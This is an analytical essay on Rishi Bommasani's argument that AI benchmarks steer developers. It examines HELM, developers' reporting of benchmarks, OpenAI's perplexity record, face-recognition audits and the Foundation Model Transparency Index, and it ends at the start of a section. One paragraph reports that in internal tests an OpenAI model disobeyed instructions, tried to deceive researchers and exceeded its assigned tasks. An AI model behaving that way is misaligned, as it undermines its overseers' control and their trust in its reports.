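# Rishi Bommasani's "Evaluation for Change": benchmarks as a means of steering AI developers

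## What the essay argues

"Evaluation for Change" is a short position paper about the purpose of testing language models. Rishi Bommasani, then a doctoral student at Stanford University, posted it online in December 2022, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) published a revised version in July 2023. The ACL is the main scholarly society in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that builds systems to handle human language. People in NLP mostly treat an evaluation, meaning any organised test or scoring of a model, as a way to find out what existing models can do. Bommasani argues that an evaluation also pushes researchers towards some goals and away from others, and that people should judge it by whether the push worked.

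Bommasani did his doctorate under Percy Liang and Dan Jurafsky. He was one of more than 100 scholars who in 2021 coined the term "foundation model" for a large model that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses, such as GPT-4 or Claude. He was also a lead author of HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a suite of tests that Stanford released a month before the essay, and he says that working on it sharpened his view of evaluation. In an interview, Stanford HAI's *Fostering Effective Policy for a Brave New AI World* (2025), he said he had moved since 2020 from building and evaluating AI to governing it. He became lead author of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy and an independent chair for the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced STABL, a non-profit research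 organisation that plans, among other things, frequent open-ended tests of AI agents.

The essay deals mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes a widely cited definition of a benchmark as one or more datasets together with a metric, which researchers take to represent a task or a set of abilities. SQuAD, for instance, consists of more than 100,000 questions about passages of text. The metric scores a model's answers, and a public leaderboard can then rank models by score.

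### A lens and a force

*Evaluation for Change* (Bommasani, 2022) begins with the career of Aravind Joshi, a pioneer of the field who had died five years earlier. Joshi's early papers, from 1969 into the 1980s, contained no evaluation. His later papers contained more and more of it, which helped make evaluation normal in the study of grammar and discourse. The whole field changed in the same way. Bommasani takes it as settled that evaluation matters and asks how researchers should think about it.

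Bommasani gives two accounts of evaluation. In the first, an evaluation is a lens, a technical instrument for studying models. Scientists may use it to gain insight, while practitioners, policymakers or the public may want a clear record of what a technology does. The evaluation succeeds if it gives them the understanding they wanted. In the second account, an evaluation is a political force that directs a research community towards a scientific or social objective, and the models that matter most are those nobody has built yet. It succeeds if the community changes in the way the evaluation's designers intended.

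A test can succeed by one standard and fail by the other. If a group writes a careful test of how models handle a neglected dialect and publishes accurate scores for ten models, but nobody else ever runs it, the test has succeeded as a lens but not as a force. A test full of faulty questions might fail as a lens and still redirect a hundred laboratories. Popularity alone would not satisfy Bommasani, though, because his criterion is the *desired* change, and a field can chase high scores without getting any closer to what the test's makers cared about. He does not think the two accounts conflict or can be fully separated, but he thinks researchers talk much more readily about the first than the second.

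Other scholars had already shown that benchmarks carry values and reflect existing hierarchies, and Bommasani lists more than a dozen such works. Most of them were written to expose the unnoticed power of benchmarks, but he wants people to use that power.

### How adoption turns into power

Bommasani argues that a test describing how a system ought to behave gives people who build models a common objective to coordinate on. If they accept the objective, they move time and attention to it from other problems, later models do better on the test, and the agenda behind the test gains influence. The process depends on this acceptance, which Bommasani calls adoption and defines as the use of an evaluation by people other than its makers. A benchmark has no power when it is released and gains some only as others adopt it.

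Bommasani argues that most evaluations serve some broader agenda, so he would expect their makers to plan for adoption. He finds that NLP researchers who introduce new evaluations generally do not explain how adoption will happen or what they will do to encourage it. He suggests two methods. The gentler one is to tie the evaluation to a gathering of researchers. Organisers can run it as a shared task, in which many teams attempt the same problem and compare results, as in the SemEval series. They can also build it through a workshop, as with BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from many contributors. The stronger method is a competition with a prize, such as the Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Bommasani credits it with speeding up and redirecting research on recommender systems.

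A benchmark becomes a standard when enough researchers adopt it, and they then read a better score as progress in the underlying science. ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, was such a standard in 2012, when the strong results of a neural network called AlexNet prompted the field's turn to deep learning. WMT, a series of machine-translation tests, was another in 2017, when a new network design called the Transformer beat specialised translation systems by a wide margin. The Transformer went on to dominate the field.

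These cases are good evidence that benchmarks had authority, since each result led many people to change their methods. They are weaker evidence that research would have gone differently without the benchmarks, which Bommasani concedes is difficult to determine. The examples also come from the few benchmarks that became famous, and he does not compare them with the many that had similar ambitions but few users.

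### Evaluation against resources

Bommasani then asks how much power evaluation has. He cannot measure this in absolute terms, so he compares evaluation with resources, meaning money, computing power and engineering support, which he treats as one force for brevity. Conversations, conference talks and social media also influence research, but he considers them too diffuse to push it in any one direction. He conjectures that resources govern research on language models far more than evaluation does, and that evaluation is losing influence. Because so much other work in NLP builds on language models, the forces that shape research on them also shape much of the field.

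Part of the essay's argument is that nearly all the influential models came from institutions with a great deal of money. Bommasani returned to this point in the interview with Stanford HAI three years later, saying that the capital required had made it hard for universities to build cutting-edge models.

Another part concerns the way developers plan. A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and the computing power spent on it. The law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, which Bommasani cites, has the form

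L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and D is the amount of training text. E is an error that no increase in scale removes, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. Training costs roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore work out which combination of N and D gives the lowest error. Bommasani's point is that this frames the making of a language model as a problem of allocating resources efficiently. Evaluation supplies the vertical axis of the graph and little more. The quantity on that axis is usually a single one, prediction error or its close relative perplexity, and developers care mainly that the curve be predictable.

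The same fact supports a different reading, in which one narrow evaluation had prevailed and resources were the means of pursuing it. Prediction error is itself an evaluation, and by Bommasani's own test of adoption it was extremely successful, since the developers with the most money all used it to guide development. His practical proposal holds on either reading. If scaling laws drive development, researchers could fit them to a wider range of targets, giving developers other curves to plan by.

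The rest of Bommasani's evidence is a count of the datasets used in 32 papers that introduced language models, among them GPT-3, PaLM, Gopher and BLOOM. Only one dataset, RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), appeared in more than half of the papers. It tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Its wide use may owe little to its merits. Bommasani notes that RTE was the only dataset in both GLUE and SuperGLUE, two popular benchmark suites, and that this probably explains its reach.

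The count comes from the HELM project. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues found 405 datasets in use across the major papers. The original publications for Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no datasets in common, and several commercial models had no public results. When two papers did share a dataset, their scores were often not comparable. On HellaSwag, one of the most common datasets, some developers first trained the model further on the task, while others only prompted it. Differences in prompting could change the same model's accuracy on the same test from 30% to 80%.

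Bommasani concludes that evaluations were not adopted widely enough to drive change. The figures support the claim that no single benchmark coordinated work on language models in 2022, but they are weaker evidence for the comparison with money. A paper lists the results its authors chose to publish, and these may differ from the tests that guided them during development. Two laboratories may also follow different benchmarks, each of them closely. A count from one moment cannot establish a decline without the same count for earlier years. The essay has no such counts, so "conjecture", the word Bommasani uses in the abstract, is accurate.

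### Why evaluation might admit more people

Bommasani thinks it matters which force steers AI research because he values pluralism, by which he means letting many people and many values shape its direction. The few people who control the money tend to have commercial motives and to come from a narrow part of the population, and they may advance agendas that reflect this. He believes the structure of evaluation is better suited to wide participation. Many people can contribute tasks to one benchmark, as they did with BIG-bench, and one benchmark can score several qualities, as HELM does with accuracy, robustness, fairness, efficiency and others.

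He also thought it was a good time to create new benchmarks. Older benchmarks had to include a large set of training examples, which made up about 80% of SQuAD. Foundation models can attempt a task after seeing a few examples or none, so a new benchmark needs only the test questions and should be cheaper to make. Several community projects had shown that large groups could design evaluations together. The oldest was Universal Dependencies, a shared scheme for annotating grammar across languages. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, had also opened a track for papers on datasets and benchmarks, which gave researchers more credit for making them.

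Bommasani says that most of the community projects he admires did not push research in any very clear direction, with Universal Dependencies a partial exception. This may be because contributors who disagree about what matters tend to produce a broad collection of tasks, which gives a developer little reason to work on one thing before another. He hopes that later projects will use their power more deliberately, but he does not explain how a group would agree on an aim while remaining pluralistic. Making benchmarks cheaper to build also solves only half the problem, since on his own account a benchmark has no power until others adopt it, and he admits that how adoption happens is less clear.

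### Is the power legitimate?

A few researchers usually create a benchmark, but it may end up directing the work of thousands. Using benchmarks to steer developers therefore raises what Bommasani calls value imposition, the worry that a few people are pressing their values on everyone else. His reply follows from his account of power, in which only users can give a benchmark influence. Nothing obliges the first users to choose it, and their consent suggests to him that the power of evaluation is "generally and, at least, initially legitimate". On a slide for *Holistically Evaluating Language Models*, a guest lecture at MIT, he left out the qualifications and wrote "Evaluation's power is legitimate".

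Bommasani grants that continued adoption of a benchmark is "more complicated" than early adoption because benchmarks have inertia. Reviewers expect to see results on established benchmarks. Developers also have to compare new models with older ones, and if the older models are not public or are laborious to retest, it is easiest to use the same benchmarks as the earlier papers. Researchers can keep using a benchmark for years after others have published strong reasons to retire it.

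If adoption gives a benchmark its power, the argument from consent justifies rather little of that power. Early adopters choose freely, but at that point the benchmark hardly influences anyone. By the time it can direct a field, most of its users would be at a disadvantage if they left it out. Bommasani's remedy is to keep evaluations changing, through new rounds, new versions or continuously updated tests, so that a benchmark stays in use only if it continues to merit it. This addresses staleness but does less about imposition, because somebody still decides what goes into each new version, and often it will be the original makers.

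Branford and Kraft raise a related objection, drawing on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. They argue that benchmarking can harm smaller laboratories and marginalised groups of users through normal, individually defensible practices, without anyone doing wrong. If so, many free choices can still add up to an unjust arrangement, and the freedom of each choice does not answer the objection. The people who use the finished systems also had no part in choosing the benchmark. The interviews with practitioners in *More than Marketing?* (2024) are relevant to how free the choice is. Many practitioners saw benchmarks as a main driver of advances in AI but hesitated to base substantive decisions on the scores, and their acceptance of benchmarks depended heavily on social influence. They were using benchmarks already in circulation, so these findings do not affect Bommasani's point about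 the earliest adopters.

The other weakness concerns who gets to make benchmarks. Bommasani cites a 2021 study by Bernard Koch and colleagues, which found that the makers of influential datasets cluster at elite universities such as Stanford and Princeton and at companies such as Microsoft and Google. Expense is part of the reason. ImageNet was very costly for its time. Liang and colleagues report that running HELM on 30 models took $38,001 in fees for the commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours for the open ones. A rich company could easily afford this, but many university groups could not spend that much on a single project. Evaluation therefore depends to some degree on the resources Bommasani contrasts it with, and some of the institutions that dominate model building also supply the tests. Evaluation can still be more open than money, as he claims, because writing a good test costs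 far less than training a large model, but the gap is narrower than his contrast between the two forces suggests.

### Concessions and revisions

Bommasani describes his position paper as deliberately "evocative and opinionated" and acknowledges that some of its claims lack unequivocal evidence. He calls the pluralist vision an unresolved aspiration, because nobody yet knew how much adoption broad or participatory benchmarks would get. He allows that money and pluralism might be compatible under other arrangements, such as volunteers pooling their computers to train a model. But he writes that thinking about evaluation in terms of power is likely to be useful "under all conditions", even if his forecasts prove wrong.

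He also explains why he left out other possible influences. Research norms, such as checklists for reproducibility, had little effect on which topics people chose. Regulation had almost no visible effect on most language technology, and even less on research. Auditing and advocacy had little influence in NLP either, but audits of face recognition had influenced computer vision research, and he thinks something similar could happen with language models.

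The ACL version of *Evaluation for Change* (Bommasani, 2023) keeps every step of the argument but changes some of its support. The main omission is a statistic from the 2022 text, which stated that 30 prominent models had been tested on only 17.9% of HELM's scenarios. A scenario is one test setting, defined by its task, domain and language. According to the HELM paper, the figure is the average share of the suite's 16 core scenarios on which anyone had previously tested each model, based on results pooled from earlier publications. It therefore measures how far past testing happened to match a list Stanford had only just drawn up, which is a poor guide to whether developers shared benchmarks with one another. The 2023 version replaces the statistic with the simpler observation that some papers had no evaluation datasets in common.

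Smaller edits changed the "conservative agendas" of rich institutions to "particular agendas" and "strong inertia" to "inertia". Others removed a footnote that set aside the question of whether other forces in NLP are legitimate, and a closing maxim modelled on a line wrongly attributed to Gandhi. The hope that HELM, BIG-bench and similar projects might be widely adopted moved from the main text to a footnote.

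A new footnote qualifies the remarks on regulation. It names the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the institute's mandate under the CHIPS and Science Act to develop testbeds for AI, and a draft of the EU AI Act that would have required developers to test foundation models on public benchmarks. Bommasani thought any of these could change the status quo. They would also lead to adoption that isn't voluntary, though his defence of its legitimacy depends on voluntary choice. Branford and Kraft point out that the Act the EU later passed requires high-risk systems to be benchmarked for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and that their access to the market depends on it.

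## Did developers adopt the benchmark? The record of HELM

In the essay, Bommasani named HELM, BIG-bench and a library of testing tools from Hugging Face as three recent projects that might help evaluation gain the wide adoption it lacked. HELM is a good test of his criterion because he helped lead it and its makers were open about what they hoped to change. By his standard, it succeeded only if language model developers went on to work differently.

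### The values in HELM's design

Liang and colleagues open the HELM paper with "Benchmarks orient AI". They listed the uses people might have for a language model and the qualities they might want in it, then chose those they could feasibly test. The first version had 42 scenarios. The 16 core scenarios, all in English, covered six tasks that ordinary users meet, such as question answering and summarisation. The other 26 were used in narrower studies of subjects such as reasoning, copyright and disinformation. The team tested 30 models from 12 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic.

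The team used seven kinds of metric on the 16 core scenarios: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Robustness is a model's worst accuracy when testers add disturbances such as typing errors, and fairness is its worst accuracy under changes such as a switch of dialect. The team measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric.

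Scoring these qualities side by side expresses a view of what a good model is. Most earlier suites scored accuracy and left qualities such as toxicity to separate datasets, which developers could easily skip. Liang and colleagues thought this made the other qualities "second-class citizens", so they measured them on the same tasks as accuracy. The results revealed weaknesses that an accuracy table would have hidden. TNLG v2, a large model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had the third-best accuracy on NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, but its accuracy fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when disturbances were added to the text. Meta's OPT was the most accurate model on a set of tweets, but it predicted African American English much less well than White English (2.114 bits per byte against 1.506, where lower is better).

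These were exceptions, though. Across all the scenarios, accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore usually have improved on the other two as well, so one could not tell from rising robustness or fairness scores whether HELM had persuaded anyone to pursue them.

The team also used its prompts to try to steer developers, with the stated aim of encouraging models that respond reliably to ordinary language without special wording for each one. It gave every model the same plain instructions and five worked examples, although it knew that cleverer prompting would produce better scores. Developers have since moved a long way towards such models, but they had started before HELM existed. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had the best accuracy, robustness and fairness in HELM's first results, already had instruction tuning,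 meaning extra training in following requests. So the change a benchmark's makers want can happen without the benchmark causing it.

### Who ran the tests

With HELM, the average model's coverage of the core scenarios rose from 17.9% to 96.0%, or from about three of the 16 to a little over 15. Technical problems with particular models accounted for the remaining 4%. The improvement was larger than these figures suggest, because earlier testers had used varying conditions, while HELM tested all the models in the same way.

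The HELM team ran these tests itself, making 4,939 runs, each of one model on one scenario, and sending more than 17 million queries. The rise in coverage shows that Stanford measured the models much better than anyone had before, so HELM succeeded as a lens. It doesn't show that developers adopted the benchmark, because coverage would have risen just as far if they had all ignored the results. Some developers must have cooperated, because the 30 models included closed ones that outsiders could not otherwise have tested. But letting Stanford test a model is a much smaller commitment than using the benchmark to decide what to build.

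### Later leaderboards and the end of new results

Stanford followed the first version with narrower leaderboards, including HELM Lite, HELM Capabilities, HELM Safety and HELM Arabic. The project began at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), whose documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists ten papers that used the software, including the original. The later papers extended the method to images, sound, tables and medicine.

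Using the software is a kind of adoption, but it doesn't commit anyone to HELM's values. The documentation's example for new users tests GPT-2, an old model, on up to ten philosophy questions from MMLU, a popular set of exam questions. A researcher can run such a test for accuracy alone and never look at bias or toxicity.

HELM Safety combines five existing tests, including BBQ, which measures social bias, and HarmBench, which covers harassment and misinformation. It departs somewhat from HELM's original design by scoring safety on separate datasets from those used to test general ability. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, calls it one of the few standardised suites for safety and responsibility. The chapter reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, while models from 2023 scored lower. Developers clearly improved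 on whatever HELM Safety measures, but they had many other reasons to make models refuse harmful requests, and the scores don't show how much of the improvement was due to the leaderboard.

One developer, Arabic.AI, worked directly with Stanford to produce the leaderboard that Mai, Taleb and Elhagry describe in *HELM Arabic*. It combines seven existing Arabic benchmarks, covering subjects including school exams, grammar and safety. Arabic.AI's own model, LLM-X, had the highest average and came first on six of the seven. The collaboration gave the company an interest in the result, but Stanford published every request and response, so anyone can check it. The choice of models may also have affected the result. The team turned off "thinking", the step-by-step reasoning many models do before answering, and left out any model that cannot work without it. The team later found that a bug had removed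 the accompanying passages from some questions, and in June 2026 it published a correction that changed some scores slightly.

By then the project had largely stopped. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Volunteers maintain the code as time allows, and the existing leaderboards stay online, but Stanford adds no new features or results. Some tests may stop working as companies retire models or change how outsiders access them. Stanford CRFM gives no reason for the decision, though it cites a "lack of bandwidth" to explain why the maintainers can no longer support research collaborations.

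Nobody is now adding results to HELM's official leaderboards, which matters for the essay's argument about legitimacy. Bommasani's answer to benchmarks that outlive their usefulness was to keep revising them, and he gave HELM's successive versions as an example. Liang and colleagues had likewise promised a "living benchmark".

### What developers report now

HELM was only one attempt, and Bommasani's conjecture concerned evaluation in general. He found that in 2022 language model developers had hardly any benchmarks in common. Stanford HAI has since checked which benchmarks developers reported for seven prominent models from 2025, out of nine on capability and nine on safety and responsibility.

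| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Safety and responsibility benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers filled 36 of the 63 possible entries for capability but only 5 of the 63 for safety and responsibility. Almost all the developers reported some version of MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), though SWE-bench Verified is no longer a useful measure. In the 2022 count, only RTE was reported that widely.

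The two counts are not strictly comparable. Liang and colleagues recorded every dataset in the papers they read, while Stanford HAI started from a list of well-known benchmarks, which will show more overlap. Even so, a small set of capability tests has become the standard way for companies to present a new model. Bommasani thought that evaluation was losing power partly because it lacked this kind of adoption, a reason that no longer holds for capability tests.

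Developers have a much worse record of reporting the qualities that HELM measured alongside accuracy. BBQ and HarmBench, both part of HELM Safety, were among the benchmarks that most of these developers did not report. HELM itself is on neither of Stanford HAI's lists, so they don't show whether any developer has cited it. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) describes a 2025 review in which Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting of bias and environmental impact was often sparse and declining. Outside researchers tested for harmful content and unequal performance more rigorously than developers did.

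Stanford HAI cautions against concluding that companies ignore safety. Companies run their own tests and hire people to attack their models, but they rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. Some of the qualities are also hard to score with one general measure, since a measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may not suit a clinic. Widely followed testing organisations such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis concentrate on reasoning, coding and mathematics, so a good score on bias does little for a developer's reputation.

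Like the 2022 count, this evidence covers only what companies publish. A developer can run a popular test on a finished model a week before release and change nothing about the model as a result. Learning which measures guide development would require information from inside the companies.

### OpenAI's loss record and a cancelled release

OpenAI gave outsiders a partial view in the autumn of 2026. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of pretraining loss, which is the prediction error of a model after its main training on text and before later training for particular tasks. This is the quantity on the vertical axis of the scaling laws that Bommasani discussed. OpenAI reports it as log-perplexity:

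log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of pieces in a text, and p is the probability the model assigned to each piece, xᵢ, given the pieces before it. A lower value means the model predicted the text better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the geometric average probability of the correct next piece rose from about 37% to 47%.

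The record covers 13 models, all scored on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain analysed it for METR, which tests advanced models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The record supports Bommasani's observation that a leading developer follows its prediction error closely, but it fits less well with his division between evaluation and resources. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus attributes much of the recent acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of computing power rather than more of it. To that extent, researchers are finding better methods while trying to lower prediction error, which is how Bommasani said a successful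 evaluation works.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, also wants other companies to adopt perplexity, both as a way to compare developers and as a basis for shared safety standards, including efforts to pace the development of AI. This is evaluation for change in Bommasani's sense, since Pachocki hopes that adoption will alter what companies do. But the proposal has little of the pluralism Bommasani hoped for. HELM used seven kinds of metric so that different values could count, whereas Pachocki proposes a single number, and OpenAI computed its own figures on private code.

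Models also improve in ways this number doesn't measure. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared perplexity with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, for reasoning models whose parameters are public. Among models with equal perplexity, ability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to closed models such as OpenAI's. If it does, roughly half of the improvement comes from work after the main training, and the loss record doesn't show which tests guide that work.

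Test results led OpenAI to withhold a model in which it had invested heavily. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company had confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, which follows *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI had planned an October launch and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks that the model would carry out without human help. In internal tests, however, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had already described an evaluation of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) that could block even internal use.

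The cancellation is better evidence of influence than any published score, because OpenAI gave up a product after seeing the results. It counts against the claim that resources far outweigh evaluation, though it is a single case and concerns a release, while Bommasani was writing about the direction of research. OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and decided what should follow from a failure. The evaluation therefore had force because the company that controlled the resources chose to act on it, and not, as Bommasani described, because a community of researchers had adopted it.

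OpenAI was offering a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 18 November, according to a headline on overfeed.news. If the failed tests led OpenAI's researchers to train that model differently, the tests had the kind of effect Bommasani wanted, within one company. The release dates alone are not enough to establish that the tests changed how the model was trained.

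## Did companies change after being publicly scored?

OpenAI cancelled a release because of its own tests. Outsiders can't cancel a company's release, but they can publish a score and see how the company responds. Bommasani's essay was about NLP research, where he thought auditing had little influence, so studies of companies extend his argument to a setting he did not cover. These studies have an advantage over HELM's record because researchers measured some of the same companies before and after publishing the scores.

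### The face-recognition audits

The best-known example is Gender Shades, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. In May 2017 they tested three products that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman: IBM's, Microsoft's, and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. Some existing collections of test photographs contained as few as 5% darker-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru made their own from pictures of members of parliament, of whom about 46% had darker skin and 45% were women. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

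Buolamwini and Gebru followed a practice from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw warn the manufacturer before they tell the public. In December 2017 they sent IBM, Microsoft and Face++ a version of the paper without company names, and in February 2018 they published the names. Naming the three rivals together put pressure on each of them, because customers and journalists could see if one repaired its software and another did not. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190.

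In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not named. They divided the photographs into four groups by sex and skin type. The gap in the table is the error rate for the worst-served group minus the rate for the best-served group, in percentage points.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
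|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.37 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

The named companies' overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points, and they did not narrow the gap by making their software worse for lighter-skinned men. Amazon and Kairos had the highest overall error rates of the five companies, at 8.66% and 6.60%.

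The researchers did not publish the photographs or give them to any company between the two audits. If they had, a company could have trained its software on those faces and scored well without improving on any others. This protection was only partial, because the paper explained how to rebuild the collection, and IBM tested its new software on a replica. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

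The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks. To estimate the effect of naming a company, one would calculate

effect = (G₁ − G₀ for named companies) − (G₁ − G₀ for unnamed companies)

where G₀ is the gap in 2017 and G₁ the gap in 2018. Nobody measured G₀ for Amazon or Kairos. They might have been improving too, from a worse start. Amazon is unlikely to have improved as much as the others, though. The named companies narrowed their gaps by about 22 points on average, so Amazon would have had to start at about 54 points, with an error rate for its worst-served group higher than guessing would produce. But it could have improved by a smaller amount, which leaves the size of the effect unknown. Kairos was also a poor example of a company the study had not touched, since its chief executive had responded to Gender Shades in public.

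IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. These references, together with the speed and size of the changes, make it very likely that the audit prompted at least those two companies to act.

The improvement may have been narrow. Auditors had publicly tested Amazon and Microsoft on guessing sex, and *Saving Face* (2020) found that both companies had their smallest gaps on that task. It suggested that companies may fix only the tasks that auditors publicise. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on another task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. IBM's response also created a new problem, because it tried to make its data more varied by collecting photographs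 from Flickr, whose users had never agreed to the use of their pictures in face recognition.

### How the Transparency Index is supposed to work

In October 2023 Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index (the Index), which scores developers on what they tell the public about their most important model. Each of its 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the developer discloses the wages it pays to people who prepare training data. The indicators cover the resources that went into the model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. Two researchers separately score every indicator and settle any disagreements, and developers can contest their scores before publication.

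The score is the number of indicators a company satisfies. It measures disclosure, so a company could earn a point by describing poor working conditions in detail. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has disputed whether the Index rewards the right kind of openness.

In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) expected the scores to lead journalists, customers, investors and policymakers to notice secretive companies and press them to disclose more. The indicators would also give companies concrete targets, and employees who already wanted more disclosure could use the index to make their case to managers. Some companies told the team they took part because customers were asking about transparency.

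As evidence that companies can change after being publicly scored, Bommasani and colleagues cite Lauren Kogen, a media researcher at Temple University. In 2018 she evaluated an older index from Ranking Digital Rights, an organisation that scores internet and telephone companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Eight of the 12 company representatives interviewed confirmed that their companies had made changes to match the indicators more closely. People from four companies that the index did not cover said that it had influenced them or probably would within three years. The organisation's director, Rebecca MacKinnon, told DW Akademie (2018) that 17 of 22 companies had made changes in the previous year, many of them in direct response to their evaluations. The method had stayed the same over that year, which makes the results easier to compare. But Ranking Digital Rights had hired Kogen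 for the evaluation, and company officials who agree to such an interview may view the index more favourably than others do.

Kogen also interviewed 14 civil society groups, which might use a bad score to pressure a company, and described the results in Ranking Digital Rights' *Using Data to Support Social Movements* (2022). An index gives activists information that journalists regard as credible, along with evidence of misconduct that shrinking newsrooms can seldom afford to gather. Different groups can also use the same figures to tell different stories. Her journal article, *From Statistics to Stories* (2024), concludes that indices can help social movements under certain circumstances. But many of the groups did not know what to do with the data. Each edition contained tens of thousands of data points, and the groups had small, overworked staffs.

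Not all of the gains have lasted. Ranking Digital Rights (2025) found that the largest technology companies were making little progress on human rights, and that some were retreating from transparency altogether. X, formerly Twitter, fell to seventh after a long time in first place. Elon Musk had bought the company in 2022 and evidently did not maintain its record under the previous owners.

### Three editions of the Index

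The Index team has published three sets of scores.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Lowest | 12 | 33 | 14 |
| Source of information | Team's own search | Developers' reports | Developers' reports for 7, team's search for 6 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | Revised 100 |

The averages suggest that companies became more transparent and then less so, but they are hard to compare because the team changed its method in 2024 and its indicators in 2025, and scored a different list of companies each time.

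### The rise in 2024

For the first edition, the team searched the internet for information the companies had published. In 2024 it asked companies to report on themselves and invited them to include information they had never released. Information that companies first released during this process contributed 14.2 points to the average score of 58, and information that was already public contributed about 44.

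The 14.2 points are the strongest evidence that the Index changed what companies did. Companies published this information in reports written for the Index, or added it to their own documents in response, so there is little doubt that the Index caused the disclosures. Writer, which sells models to businesses, disclosed that it had trained its model for 74 days on 1,024 specialised chips, emitting the equivalent of 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, scored 75 points, up from 25 in 2023 for the same model, and about half of its points were for new information.

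Other disclosures revealed very little. Several companies gained points on labour by stating that they had not hired outside workers to prepare data. OpenAI's score rose by one point, and its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting machine-written text because the tool was inaccurate.

The points for older information exceed the 2023 average by about seven. Companies may have published more in the intervening months, but they also know their own documents better than outside researchers do. Five of the eight returning developers submitted a different model. The companies also partly selected themselves, since only 14 of the 19 the team approached agreed to take part. Cohere and Inflection, which the team scored in 2023, declined.

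Bommasani and colleagues then made a comparison inspired by the second face-recognition audit. If the 2023 scores had pushed companies to become more open, the eight returning developers should have scored well above the six newcomers. The newcomers averaged 57.5, only about one point lower. The 2023 scores may still have had an effect, because the newcomers could have read the published indicators and seen how their rivals fared. Kogen's evaluation found that unscored companies responded to the older index in a similar way.

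The 2023 scores may still have had an effect, but the comparison gives little reason to think so. A simpler explanation for most of the rise is that the team asked companies for information and many supplied it.

### The fall in 2025

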